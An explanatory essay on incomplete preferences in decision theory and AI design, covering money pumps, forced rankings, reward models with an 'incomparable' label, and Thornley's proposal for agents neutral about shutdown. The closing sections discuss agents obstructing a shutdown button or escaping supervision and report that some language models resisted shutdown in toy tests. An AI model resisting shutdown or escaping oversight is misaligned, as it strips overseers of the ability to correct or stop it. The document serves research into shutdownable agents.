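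Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we shouldn't infer that it prefers hay. If we put it back where it started, it might go to the water. This is a good answer to the question of whether the agent has a preference, but it is less helpful to someone who only cares what the agent does after it sets off. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, where Wentworth thinks actual behaviour is what counts.

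An agent's past choices restrict it more when it meets offers it had never considered. Suppose it believes that A+ and B are the only options it will ever have, and takes B. If the trader then unexpectedly offers A, an extended version of Petersen's rule requires the agent to keep B. Petersen proves that past choices never impose such a requirement when the new choices involve only options the agent already knew about. He also shows that when new options appear, some choices remain free however many offers follow. This last result covers sequences without chance events.

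It also assumes that preferences are transitive and that comparability is transitive too, so if the agent can rank X against Y and Y against Z, it can rank X against Z. The options then fall into separate classes, and the agent stays free to choose between at least as many options as there are classes. The four options in the example form two classes, A with A+ and B with B+, so the agent always remains free to choose between A+ and B+.

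That last assumption is stronger than it looks, and the two-scale example satisfies it only because it has so few options. If we add (3, 3), the agent can rank it against both A and B, but still can't rank A against B. If we add (12, 12), it is better than all the others, so no free choice is left once it becomes available. Petersen's guarantee therefore applies only to options that no improvement could make comparable, which excludes careers and most other ordinary goods. For those, an agent who remembers its past choices rules out only options that are worse than something it passed up, and how many gaps that leaves open depends on the offers.

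Refusing an offer because of what you gave up earlier may be reasonable, though it is often called the sunk-cost fallacy. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a theory of rational choice with incomplete preferences that helps explain several supposed anomalies, including the sunk-cost effect and the tendency to stick with the status quo. If the clarinettist turned down a well-paid legal job, she may have a sensible reason to refuse a slightly worse one later, even though she couldn't have ranked it against music as a first choice. To act on that reason, she needs to know what she turned down. Without a record of the first swap, a committee whose members have all changed since then could easily approve the second and end up worse off.

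### What the coherence theorems assume

Writers on AI risk have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will make choices that leave it worse off than it could have been. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none shows this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as an axiom. It implies that an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't maximise expected utility, but it doesn't show whether such an agent ends up worse off. The same goes for the theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, which derive probabilities as well as utilities from an agent's preferences.

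Savage's theorem rules out incomplete preferences through its transitivity requirement rather than its completeness requirement. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) describes how he considered the difficulty of distinguishing indifference from incompleteness and chose "is not preferred to" as his basic relation. This relation is automatically complete, because an agent can't prefer each of two options to the other. But it treats options that can't be ranked as tied, which makes indifference intransitive, and the theorem needs a transitive relation.

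Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. These arguments restrict only beliefs, so an agent whose preferences do not rank law against music can pass every such test. Cox's theorem is also about degrees of belief, and does not involve losses.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid ending up worse off. Roughly, it says that a policy maximises expected utility, for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances, exactly when no other available policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent can rank the results of its actions in each circumstance, completely and transitively. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent that may get A from one policy and B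 from another and can't rank them.

Thornley traces the popular claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro's reasoning rules out cycles, but he treated preferences without cycles as if they formed a complete ranking. The two-scale preferences have no cycles, yet they leave four of the six pairs unranked.

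So the case that gaps in preferences leave an agent worse off has to rest on money pumps, which are arguments with disputable premises about what the agent remembers and how it plans. The case that violating the other axioms leaves an agent worse off rests on money pumps too. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume that preferences are complete, so if his argument for completeness fails, they don't apply to an agent with gaps. The other axioms may still be true, because they can be defended without money pumps. For example, someone might think that "better than" must be transitive because of what "better" means.

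## What a forced ranking costs and what it saves

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps if it remembers what it turned down or compares whole sequences of choices in advance. An agent with a complete ranking needs no such precautions, so closing the gaps by stipulation has some appeal. The simplest way is to give each scale a weight, add up the weighted scores and take the option with the highest total. The result is a forced ranking, because it ranks options even when the agent neither preferred one to the other nor was indifferent between them.

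Under the strict two-scale rule, positive weights always give a higher total to the option the chooser prefers, so a chooser who uses a forced ranking never picks a dominated option. A trader also can't move her from A+ to A through a series of swaps, because she accepts a swap only when the total doesn't fall, and A always totals less than A+.

The weights have to come from the range she already accepts. Suppose she thinks neither scale deserves more than twice the weight of the other. She then prefers (5, 30) to A = (10, 4), because it has the higher weighted total at every weight in that range. If a colleague sets the weight on the first scale at 0.9, A wins by 9.4 to 7.5, and the ranking overrides a preference she already had instead of supplying a missing one.

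### Small changes in weight, large changes in outcome

The drawbacks of a forced ranking come from pairs of options that her own preferences don't rank. Let D = (0, 15) be an option that scores zero on the first scale.

| Weight on the first scale | Total for A | Total for D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 6 | 10 | D |
| 0.50 | 7 | 7.5 | D |
| 0.55 | 7.3 | 6.75 | A |
| 2/3 | 8 | 5 | A |

A and D have equal totals at a weight of about 0.524. Someone who chooses a weight of 0.50 gets D, and someone who chooses 0.55 gets A. These outcomes differ by 10 points on one scale and 11 on the other, but neither person could explain why the other's weight is wrong.

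A supporter of forced rankings can reasonably reply that if a small change in the weight reverses the choice, the two totals are close, so choosing the wrong option loses little. If the correct weight is 0.55, for example, choosing D loses only about half a point. This is reassuring only if the person choosing knows that the correct weight is close to the one she used. If she knows only that it lies between 1/3 and 2/3, choosing A could lose 4 points and choosing D could lose 3. If there is no correct weight, the totals are close only because of the weights she made up.

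The same thing can happen with patients. The health authority described earlier could give one year each to the seriously ill or two years each to the same number of milder cases. If a year for a seriously ill patient counts 1.9 times as much as a year for a milder case, the authority treats the milder cases. At 2.1 times, it treats the serious ones. Boot cites a study by Erik Nord, who asked people, including medical professionals, how much total benefit they would give up to help the worst-off. The weights implied by their answers varied by a factor of 70.

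Boot infers that there is probably no single correct weight, though he accepts that disagreement alone doesn't prove this. He also thinks the two options could remain impossible to rank even if the milder cases gained four years each instead of two. A forced ranking with a weight of 3 would switch from the serious cases to the milder ones as soon as the gain per milder case passed three years.

Amartya Sen has written that incommensurable values need not cause trouble when the weights we give them are clear enough. Boot replies that the trouble arises because the weights aren't clear. He quotes G. A. Cohen, who complained that philosophers like to end their articles by leaving the weights to future work that nobody does.

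### The value of waiting

A forced ranking can also make the chooser stop looking too soon. If she weights two criteria equally, A = (10, 4) and B = (4, 10) both average 7, so the ranking gives her no reason to put off choosing.

But suppose that by next month she will care about only one of the two scales, and that it is equally likely to be either. If she takes A now, she has an even chance of scoring 10 or 4 on that scale, for an average of 7. B also averages 7. If she waits, she can choose the option that scores 10 on the scale she cares about, so waiting is worth 3 points. A forced ranker thinks waiting is worth nothing, because she expects to use the same weights next month, when both options will still score 7.

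Waiting can add at most three points here. If she is 90% sure that she will settle on the first scale, A averages 9.4, so waiting adds only 0.6. If she is equally likely to settle on a weight of 1/3 or 2/3, the better option will be worth 8, and waiting adds 1.

These averages give a point on the first scale, if she ends up caring about that scale, the same value as a point on the second, if she ends up caring about that one. This is the kind of exchange rate she lacks. If she divides every score on the second scale by ten, A becomes (10, 0.4), B becomes (4, 1), and waiting adds 0.3 points instead of 3.

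If waiting loses her nothing, she can see that it is a good idea without knowing the exchange rate. Whichever scale she settles on, she does at least as well as if she had taken A today, and on one scale she does better. The same is true of B. But if waiting lowers her result by a point on each scale, she gets 9 whichever scale she settles on, while A would have given her 10 on one and 4 on the other. To decide whether waiting is still worthwhile, she has to average across the scales, so she may have a gap about whether to wait as well as about what to choose.

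Waiting has no value if nothing will ever settle the matter. At the deadline she will still be unable to rank A and B and will have to pick one, as she could have done today, and the delay will have left her worse off. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) point out in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* that most economic models of deferred choice assume the person expects to resolve her uncertainty in time. They relate this to Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which further thought or information might remove, and assertive incompleteness, which the person regards as final. If she thinks she has a one-in-three chance of settling on a single scale, waiting is worth 1 point instead of 3.

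The loss occurs when someone treats a guess about her weights as final and then makes a choice she can't reverse. If she could freely swap A for B next month, she would lose nothing by taking A now. Completeness alone doesn't cause the loss, because she could treat her weights as a guess and still rank all her options, with waiting above both A and B.

### Goods that a price may damage

Any set of weights implies a rate at which the chooser would trade points on one scale for points on another. If the first scale is income and the second is friendship, equal weights mean the chooser would give up 3 points of friendship for anything over 3 points of income. Some philosophers think that a person willing to state such a rate has already lost something.

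Raz gives the example of someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributes people's indignation at such an offer partly to what the exchange would symbolise. He argues that to be capable of companionship, you have to believe that companionship can't be ranked against money. The argument extends to friendship, since someone who would drop her friends for a specific sum is a poor friend.

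Raz thinks that someone who takes money over companionship has chosen a kind of life that may be fulfilling in many ways but doesn't include companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Another difficulty is that many devoted couples accept well-paid jobs that separate them for months. If they would still be insulted by Raz's offer, the offence seems to come from making the exchange explicit. If so, an unstated ranking may do less harm than a stated price.

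Elizabeth Anderson argues that we often have no good reason to compare such goods. If the only way to save your dying mother were to give up a friendship, you would ask what you owe your mother and your friend, without working out which relationship is worth more overall. Chang replies that Anderson assumes two goods must share some value to be comparable, and that this need not be true.

Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive as well as confusing. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on forbidden thoughts. Two of them dealt with taboo trade-offs, which set money against something a community holds sacred. One of these two compared political activists' reactions to ordinary purchases, such as houses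 or a gardener's services, with their reactions to paying for things that nobody may legally sell, such as human organs.

People responded to the taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and with acts that Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing, which reaffirm the threatened value. Drawing on Raz, they also predict that observers will be angrier the longer someone considers a taboo trade-off, even if that person rejects it. They sum up the idea as "to compare is to destroy". The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*, citing a later review of this research, reports that 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and in adoption.

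Someone who is outraged by organ markets has a definite preference against them, so outrage is not a preferential gap. Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance. If that means even the smallest amount of the sacred value outranks any amount of other values, the result is a lexicographic ranking, which is complete.

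In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas compared choices among ordinary goods, money, and things like friendship that lose some of their value when people trade them. Choices between money and things like friendship were the easiest, and participants tended not to choose the money. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people follow a rule in these cases instead of calculating a trade-off.

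These findings suggest that pricing a good can do damage, but not that ranking it does. A person who always puts her friends before her income has ranked the two without putting a price on friendship. The damage may also depend on how the trade-off is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or as a tragic choice. He also notes economists' reply that scarcity makes such trade-offs unavoidable. A hospital with a fixed budget may refuse to put a price on a life, but its spending decisions will imply one.

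### What it costs to leave the gap open

A graduate who can't rank law against music may put off the decision. Suppose each month of delay lowers her outcome by half a point on each scale, through lost earnings and missed rehearsals. After two months, the best she can get is (9, 3) or (3, 9). Whichever career she then chooses, she is a point worse off on both scales than if she had chosen it at the start. She loses as much through delay alone as the agent that began with A+ lost to the trader.

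Gaps can also cause the inertia and missed gains described earlier, as when she refuses to swap A for B and so never reaches A+. A forced ranking does not always prevent missed gains. With a weight of 0.45 on the first scale, she ranks B above A and A+ above B, so she accepts both swaps. With a weight of 0.6, she ranks A above B and refuses the first swap, so she still misses A+ unless she looks ahead.

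A forced ranking is more reliably useful when several people have to decide similar cases. If two officials both follow Sen's rule, one may fund the serious cases in her district while the other funds the milder cases in his. Neither has made a mistake, but two patients with the same illness get different treatment because of where they live. A published weight prevents this even if the weight is arbitrary, just as a country has good reason to choose a side of the road to drive on even though neither side is better. The authority then makes the arbitrary decision once, in public, where people can object to it.

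Gaps may also be unpleasant in themselves. Arlegi and colleagues use axioms, rather than an experiment, to work out how someone who dislikes gaps would rank menus. This person would rather be offered only A, or only B, than have to choose between them. She differs from someone who fears temptation. A dieter may prefer a menu with only salad to one with salad and cake, but she still prefers having both to having only cake.

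Arlegi and colleagues distinguish two forms of this aversion. In the intrinsic form, people dislike having any pair of options on the menu that they can't rank, while in the instrumental form they mind only when both options are undominated. A vegetarian with the instrumental form doesn't mind being unable to rank chicken against turkey if the menu has a vegetarian dish.

| Menu | New option | Intrinsic aversion | Instrumental aversion |
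|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Worse | Worse |
| (12, 12) and A | B | Worse | No change |
| A and B | A+ | Worse | Better |
| A and B | (12, 12) | Better | Better |

In the third row, someone with intrinsic aversion would rather not have the improved legal job on the menu, because it adds another option she can't rank against music. That seems perverse if she only has to pick one career. Arlegi and colleagues think intrinsic aversion makes more sense when the task is to rank everyone on a list, such as candidates for several posts, because every pair that can't be ranked makes that task harder.

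Their model leaves out cases where the person is sure that two options are equally good, and assumes that every missing preference is something of a dilemma. It therefore applies better to choosing a career than to choosing a tin of soup. They also show that a person can dislike having gaps in her preferences and still want to keep her options open, if she expects to resolve some of those gaps later.

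A forced ranking removes the gaps in a person's preferences, but it removes the discomfort of choosing only if the person believes in the ranking. Arlegi and colleagues mention the heroine of William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prisoner in Auschwitz who has to choose which of her two children will die. A set of weights that ranked one child above the other could not comfort her.

### Preferring one without thinking it better

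Andreou (2005), in *Incommensurable alternatives and rational choice*, argues that reflecting on incommensurability suggests we should have complete preferences, even over incommensurable alternatives. She also holds that completeness and incommensurability are compatible, although they appear not to be.

Someone can clearly prefer music to law without believing that music is the better career. It is less obvious that she *should* have a preference. One practical argument is that she has to act, and she will do better at either career if she isn't still torn between them. This requirement is also much weaker than the completeness axiom because it covers only the alternatives she faces, so Aumann's doubts about comparing all possible lotteries don't count against it.

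If someone can't rank a career in music against one in law because the two are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, she can adopt either preference without making a mistake. If they are incomparable in his sense, she would be wrong to rank them at all. Even when a preference is permissible, she may not need one. If she intends to become a musician, she can practise every day without deciding the exact salary at which she would have chosen law.

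An agent can also have complete choices without complete preferences. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes an agent with two relations. The first contains the rankings the agent finds obvious, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second contains the agent's choices from every pair, so it is complete but may have cycles. The choices must include all the obvious rankings and fit with them. If A+ is obviously better than A, and the agent would choose A over B, it must also choose A+ over B. But the agent may still choose in a cycle, with A over B, B over M = (6, 6), and M over A, because none of those rankings is obvious.

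An agent can always choose between two options, even when it can't rank them, and keep a record of which choices were arbitrary. A forced ranking loses that record. Anyone who later learns from the choices, such as an experimenter or a developer who trains an AI system on people's comparisons, can't tell an arbitrary pick from a firm preference. The agent that keeps the record would still need to plan ahead, since its choices could form a cycle that a trader might exploit.

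### Refining the options first

Sometimes a chooser can avoid both the gap and the arbitrary weights by finding a better option. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, recommend that agents "refine, then maximize". In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange that both want. At first it seems that whatever one gains, the other must lose. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" had covered several different divisions, and giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker suits both much better than cutting it in half.

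In the formal model, an agent refines an act by splitting it into two more specific versions that it hadn't previously distinguished. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

1. The agent's current estimate of the act's value equals the average of what it expects to think after the refinement. It doesn't expect to revise the estimate up or down overall.
2. The agent thinks it possible that the two versions differ in value.

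One can prove that if refinement is free, and the agent refines the act it currently ranks highest, the expected gain is always positive. Suppose that act has two versions. There is an even chance that both are worth 6, and an even chance that one is worth 9 and the other 3. An agent that acts without looking is equally likely to end up with either version, so it gets 6 on average. An agent that looks first can choose the better version, so it gets 9 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 7.5.

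If each round of refinement uses the same amount of resources and gains less than the one before, the agent should stop when the next gain would be worth less than those resources. For example, if three rounds would gain 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and each uses resources worth 0.5, the agent should stop after two, with a net gain of 1.3.

London and Mohseni then move from an agent with one utility function to an agent with two values and no agreed way to trade them off. This agent looks for a version of one option that is at least as good as every alternative on both values and better on at least one. Suppose the graduate's legal option, A = (10, 4), covers two kinds of job. A quarter of the jobs are with firms that represent orchestras and give their staff the evenings off to play, and they score (10, 13). The rest score (10, 1). The average is still (10, 4), but the first kind of job beats B = (4,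 10) on both values. She can take it without deciding how much weight to give security and fulfilment.

According to the theorem about such dilemmas, refinement has some chance of revealing a dominating option if the agent already gives some probability to refinements that would reveal one. This result is weaker than it may seem, because that probability could be one in a thousand. London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement may produce more options and leave the dilemma in place.

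The agent must also be able to choose between the versions. If the law firm decides which clients the graduate works for, she gains nothing by telling the two kinds of job apart. The first assumption excludes people who expect reflection to mislead them, such as someone who knows she always talks herself into the safer job.

A forced ranker would benefit from the orchestra job too, since it totals 11.5 at equal weights. But she may never find it, because she has an answer from her ranking before she starts looking. London and Mohseni make a similar point about arguments for maximising expected utility, which usually rest on the assumption that the agent's values are settled. They think treating values as settled is itself a decision, and often a bad one.

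### When to complete a ranking

Since a forced ranking is hardest to justify when cheaper remedies are available, it makes sense to try those first.

1. Discard the dominated options, then compare the rest over the whole range of weights that seem defensible. The graduate may be unable to say exactly how much the first scale matters, but if she is sure that it deserves more than 53% of the weight, A beats D and she can stop there.
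2. Look for better versions of the remaining options, for as long as the next search is likely to gain more than it costs.
3. Estimate the chance of settling the matter before the deadline. For A and B, if settling it means ending up with a single scale and waiting costs 1 point, waiting is worthwhile when that chance is above one in three. Set a date for the final decision, or the same argument for waiting will seem just as good next month.
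4. If the choice is personal and unlikely to recur, pick an undominated option and make a note of the ones turned down. This doesn't require a ranking.
5. Complete the ranking if the same kind of choice will keep coming up, if several people need to make it in the same way, or if nobody will remember the earlier choices. Use weights from the defensible range, and apply them only to that kind of choice. Say where the answer would change, too. A health authority that counts a year for the seriously ill as 2.1 years should tell the public that any figure below 2 would have reversed its decision.
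6. If putting a price on one of the goods would damage it, use a priority rule, a vote or a lottery instead of an exchange rate. A hospital with one free bed can give it to the most urgent patient without deciding how much money that patient's life is worth.

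## Building artificial agents that leave options unranked

One reason to build artificial agents that can leave options unranked is that developers who train a system on people's choices need to know which choices were arbitrary, especially if the system will later choose for those people. Another proposed reason is safety, since an agent that has no preference about when people shut it down may have no motive to interfere with them.

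### Why the usual methods never find a gap

Wang considers systems that choose for people while pursuing several objectives at once. The planner in a self-driving car, for instance, scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably in tests, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk. A weighted total cannot show when two paths can't be ranked, because it always puts one above the other or ties them, as any scalar reward does.

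The main alternative is to list the undominated options, which engineers call the Pareto front. In a study Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over greater distances helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but adds transport time and risk. The researchers discarded the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

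That list does not identify gaps either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both undominated if cake is one of the objectives, but hardly anyone finds the choice difficult. The list also doesn't show whether two options are tied or have a gap between them. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, or she may have a gap between them, but both bundles are undominated either way.

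Wang also rejects using a system's own hesitation to detect gaps. A 50% probability for each of two options may reflect a tie or a lack of information. A language model can output a statement that a choice is hard, but he regards this as a prediction of what people would say rather than the result of weighing objectives. That matters less if the prediction is accurate, since someone who delegates a choice may only need a warning. His practical worry is that the data for training such a predictor rarely distinguish gaps from ties and uncertainty.

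### Several reward models that must agree

Wang's solution is to give the agent a set of utilities in the form of several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent prefers one option to another only if all the models rank it higher. It is indifferent if they all score the options equally, and it has a gap if their rankings differ. Two models, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the first scale, are enough for the running example. They rank A and B differently, and also A+ and B, but both rank A+ above A.

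Wang's claim that agents designed as optimisers cannot find options incomparable is true only of agents that use a single total or a bare list of undominated options. An agent can find options incomparable by comparing the answers of two ordinary optimisers. He presents this idea without testing it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single model.

The hard part is choosing the models. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the agent still leaves A and B unranked, but A+ now scores higher than B in both models, by 7.7 to 7.3 and by 8.3 to 6.7. Whoever sets the range of weights therefore decides how much A must be sweetened before the agent ranks it above B.

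Models can also differ because they have too little data. Wang wants his models to differ only where several weightings are permissible, which could happen even if every ethicist agreed on the values involved and was certain of them. The calculation is the same in both cases, so designers have to keep track of why each model is in the set.

An agent that can't rank its options still has to act. It can ask a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference, as Sartre's student might. Wang thinks that no existing system can revise its objectives the way people do, and that building one would risk giving it objectives we don't share. Asking a person suits a policy for allocating livers, which a committee can discuss for months, but a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

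### What forced answers teach a learner

To build a reward model for a language model, developers usually show a person two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict her choices. If she can't rank the answers but has no way to say so, she has to pick one anyway. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that her choices will then appear irrational, because she may choose differently when shown the same pair again.

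The two-scale example shows what the learner gets wrong. Suppose again that she draws a fresh weight from between 1/3 and 2/3 for each choice. A standard learner, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every option a single utility and assumes that the chance of choosing X over Y depends only on the difference between their utilities. No three utilities fit her choices. If the data contain each comparison equally often, this is the best the model can do:

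| Choice | How often she makes it | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 40% |
| A+ over B | 75% | 85% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 90% |

The model ranks A+ first, B second and A last, although she has no such ranking. It also predicts that she will choose A over A+ one time in ten, a mistake she never makes.

This could affect how willing a machine is to ask for permission. In the "assistance game" that Benavoli and colleagues study, a robot can carry out its plan, do nothing, or ask a person, who may let it proceed or switch it off. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking is worth 5 if she always judges correctly and 4.2 if she is wrong one time in ten, so the robot should ask either way. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 and still expects her to be wrong one time in ten, asking is worth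 only 9, so it should act at once.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version. The robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person, but if the person makes mistakes, it does so only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what she wants. A robot that mistakes gaps in a person's preferences for errors treats a rational person as unreliable, so it may have less reason to ask her than it should. They conclude that the robot must stop assuming her preferences are complete.

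### Adding an "incomparable" label

One remedy is to let people say they can't rank the options. Developers commonly throw such comparisons away, but Drago and colleagues learn from them. In their scheme, a person gives each pair one of four labels: she prefers the first option, prefers the second, is indifferent, or finds the two incomparable.

Their model starts from how far the first option is ahead of the second on each objective. With two objectives, call these differences x and y, which are negative where the first option is behind. Each label then gets a score:

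- First preferred: (x + y)/2.
- Second preferred: −(x + y)/2.
- Indifferent: α, a positive constant.
- Incomparable: g|x − y| + β, where g is positive and β is zero or negative.

Each label's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four labels. The "incomparable" score grows when the first option does much better on one objective than on the other. For more than two objectives, this score uses the standard deviation of the differences.

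The constant g expresses how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives. If g is 1/6 and β is 0, the formula has a neat connection with the less strict rule for the two scales. When each option is ahead on one scale, "preferred" scores higher than "incomparable" exactly when the larger lead is more than twice the smaller. With α at 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Pair | First preferred | Second preferred | Indifferent | Incomparable |
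|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9% | 9% | 15% | 67% |
| A+ and B | 22% | 3% | 14% | 61% |
| A+ and A | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| (40, 4) and B | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A developer trains the model by adjusting the utilities and constants to make people's labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Training is easiest when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because a method that always moves downhill then cannot get stuck above the lowest point.

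Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model of this kind has a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every label. A reasonable model must give the highest probability to "indifferent" when the options have equal utilities on every objective, to "incomparable" when each option is hugely better on some objective, and to a preference when one option is hugely better on all of them.

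The proof uses pairs in which the first option is ahead by x on one objective and behind by x on the other, with x ranging from very negative to very positive. A convex curve that approaches a finite value at one end can never rise towards that end, so one that approaches finite values at both ends must be flat. Now suppose all four losses are convex.

1. At both ends "incomparable" is the most probable of the four labels, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. The loss is therefore flat, and the label has the same probability, p, for every x.
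2. At x = 0 "indifferent" is more probable than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2.
3. If "indifferent" kept a positive probability at either end, its loss would be finite there, so its probability could not fall on the way from x = 0 to that end. It would still be more probable than "incomparable", which contradicts step 1. Its probability must therefore shrink to zero at both ends.
4. At each end, the two preference labels then share the remaining 1 − p. Each has to stay below p, so each keeps more than 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses are also finite at both ends, and therefore flat.
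5. With three labels at constant probabilities, "indifferent" has a constant probability too. Since that probability shrinks to zero at the ends, it is zero everywhere, including x = 0, where it should be the highest of the four.

In Drago and colleagues' model, only the "incomparable" label makes the loss non-convex. The more often people use this label, the further a training run may end up from the best fit, and their bound on this error doesn't shrink to zero with more data. They give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives, but leave the problem open for three.

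Even a perfect fit to the labels may not reveal what people care about. With two objectives, the labels determine both except for their order and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same labels. Only the sum of the objectives can always be recovered. With four or more, there is also no value of g that both makes "incomparable" the most probable label in every extreme conflict and keeps it less probable than a preference whenever one option dominates the other.

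All this assumes that people use the label as intended, and Wang doubts that most respondents could. Developers could train a small group of experts to use it, but he points out that those experts would not represent everyone else.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its work competently. Thornley proved that, on certain assumptions, these aims conflict. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will try to stop people pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. (In toy tests, some recent language models have resisted shutdown.)

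Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that theorems of this kind all assume complete preferences. Thornley proposes dropping that assumption and training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect one or two coins in a short run, and three or four in a long one. It should prefer two coins to one in the short run and four to three in the long run, but have no preference between any short run and any long run.

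These have to be gaps in the agent's preferences. If the agent were indifferent between the short run with two coins and each of the long runs, it would also have to be indifferent between the long run with three coins and the one with four. These gaps are also more likely than most to survive repeated choices, because no number of extra coins makes a short run comparable with a long one.

Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Random choice between one pair of options could equally come from a tie. But if an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long run that offers three coins, and still does so when the long run offers four, it passes the small-improvement test, because the extra coin would have broken a tie.

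In the real world, an agent usually can't choose exactly when it will be shut down, but its actions can make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley shows that his proposal, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+ for these cases. When two actions have the same possible shutdown times, the agent adds up the value it would get from each action if it were shut down at each of those times, ignoring how probable the times are. It then takes the action with the higher sum.

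| Action | Chance of shutdown tonight | Value if tonight | Value if tomorrow | Expected value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Obstruct the button | 10% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

An agent that maximises expected value obstructs the button, but one that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone, because obstruction would take effort it could spend on its work and would only change probabilities that it ignores. Cullen and colleagues compare the second agent to a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment.

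The rule removes the agent's motive to stay on longer, but the agent may have other motives for interfering. If obstruction took no effort, the two sums would be equal and the rule would permit it. If supervision slowed the agent down, escaping it might raise the value of every run, short or long, and the rule would then favour escape.

Adding the values also requires someone to choose an exchange rate between coins in a short run and coins in a long one. Counting long-run coins nine times as much has the same effect as making the agent always assume that a late shutdown is nine times as likely as an early one. The agent therefore leaves runs of different lengths unranked but has definite preferences between many gambles on them.

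### Training for neutrality

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a reward function for training such agents and tests it on simple ones, each of which learned a single gridworld. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. Cullen and colleagues trained larger systems and tested them on boards that the systems had never seen. On one typical board, the agent has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. A button gives it one more move, which puts a coin worth 4 within reach.

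During training the agent plays the same board many times in a row, without seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one, and the power of λ penalises repetition. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run in the first two rounds. In the third, a perfect short run earns 0.9 and a perfect long run earns about 1.11.

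An agent with a memory could alternate between lengths. Without one, it does best by choosing each length with equal probability in every round and then collecting as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward over more than one round behaves this way.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 boards and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Their measure of neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

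| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C agent | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

An agent that chose one length 79% of the time on every board would have a neutrality of about 0.75, so that score is further from an even split than it looks. The language model had an easier task, because it read a description of the board and picked one of five courses of action.

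The PPO and A2C agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, so neutrality did not make them worse at collecting the coins within reach. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training boards.

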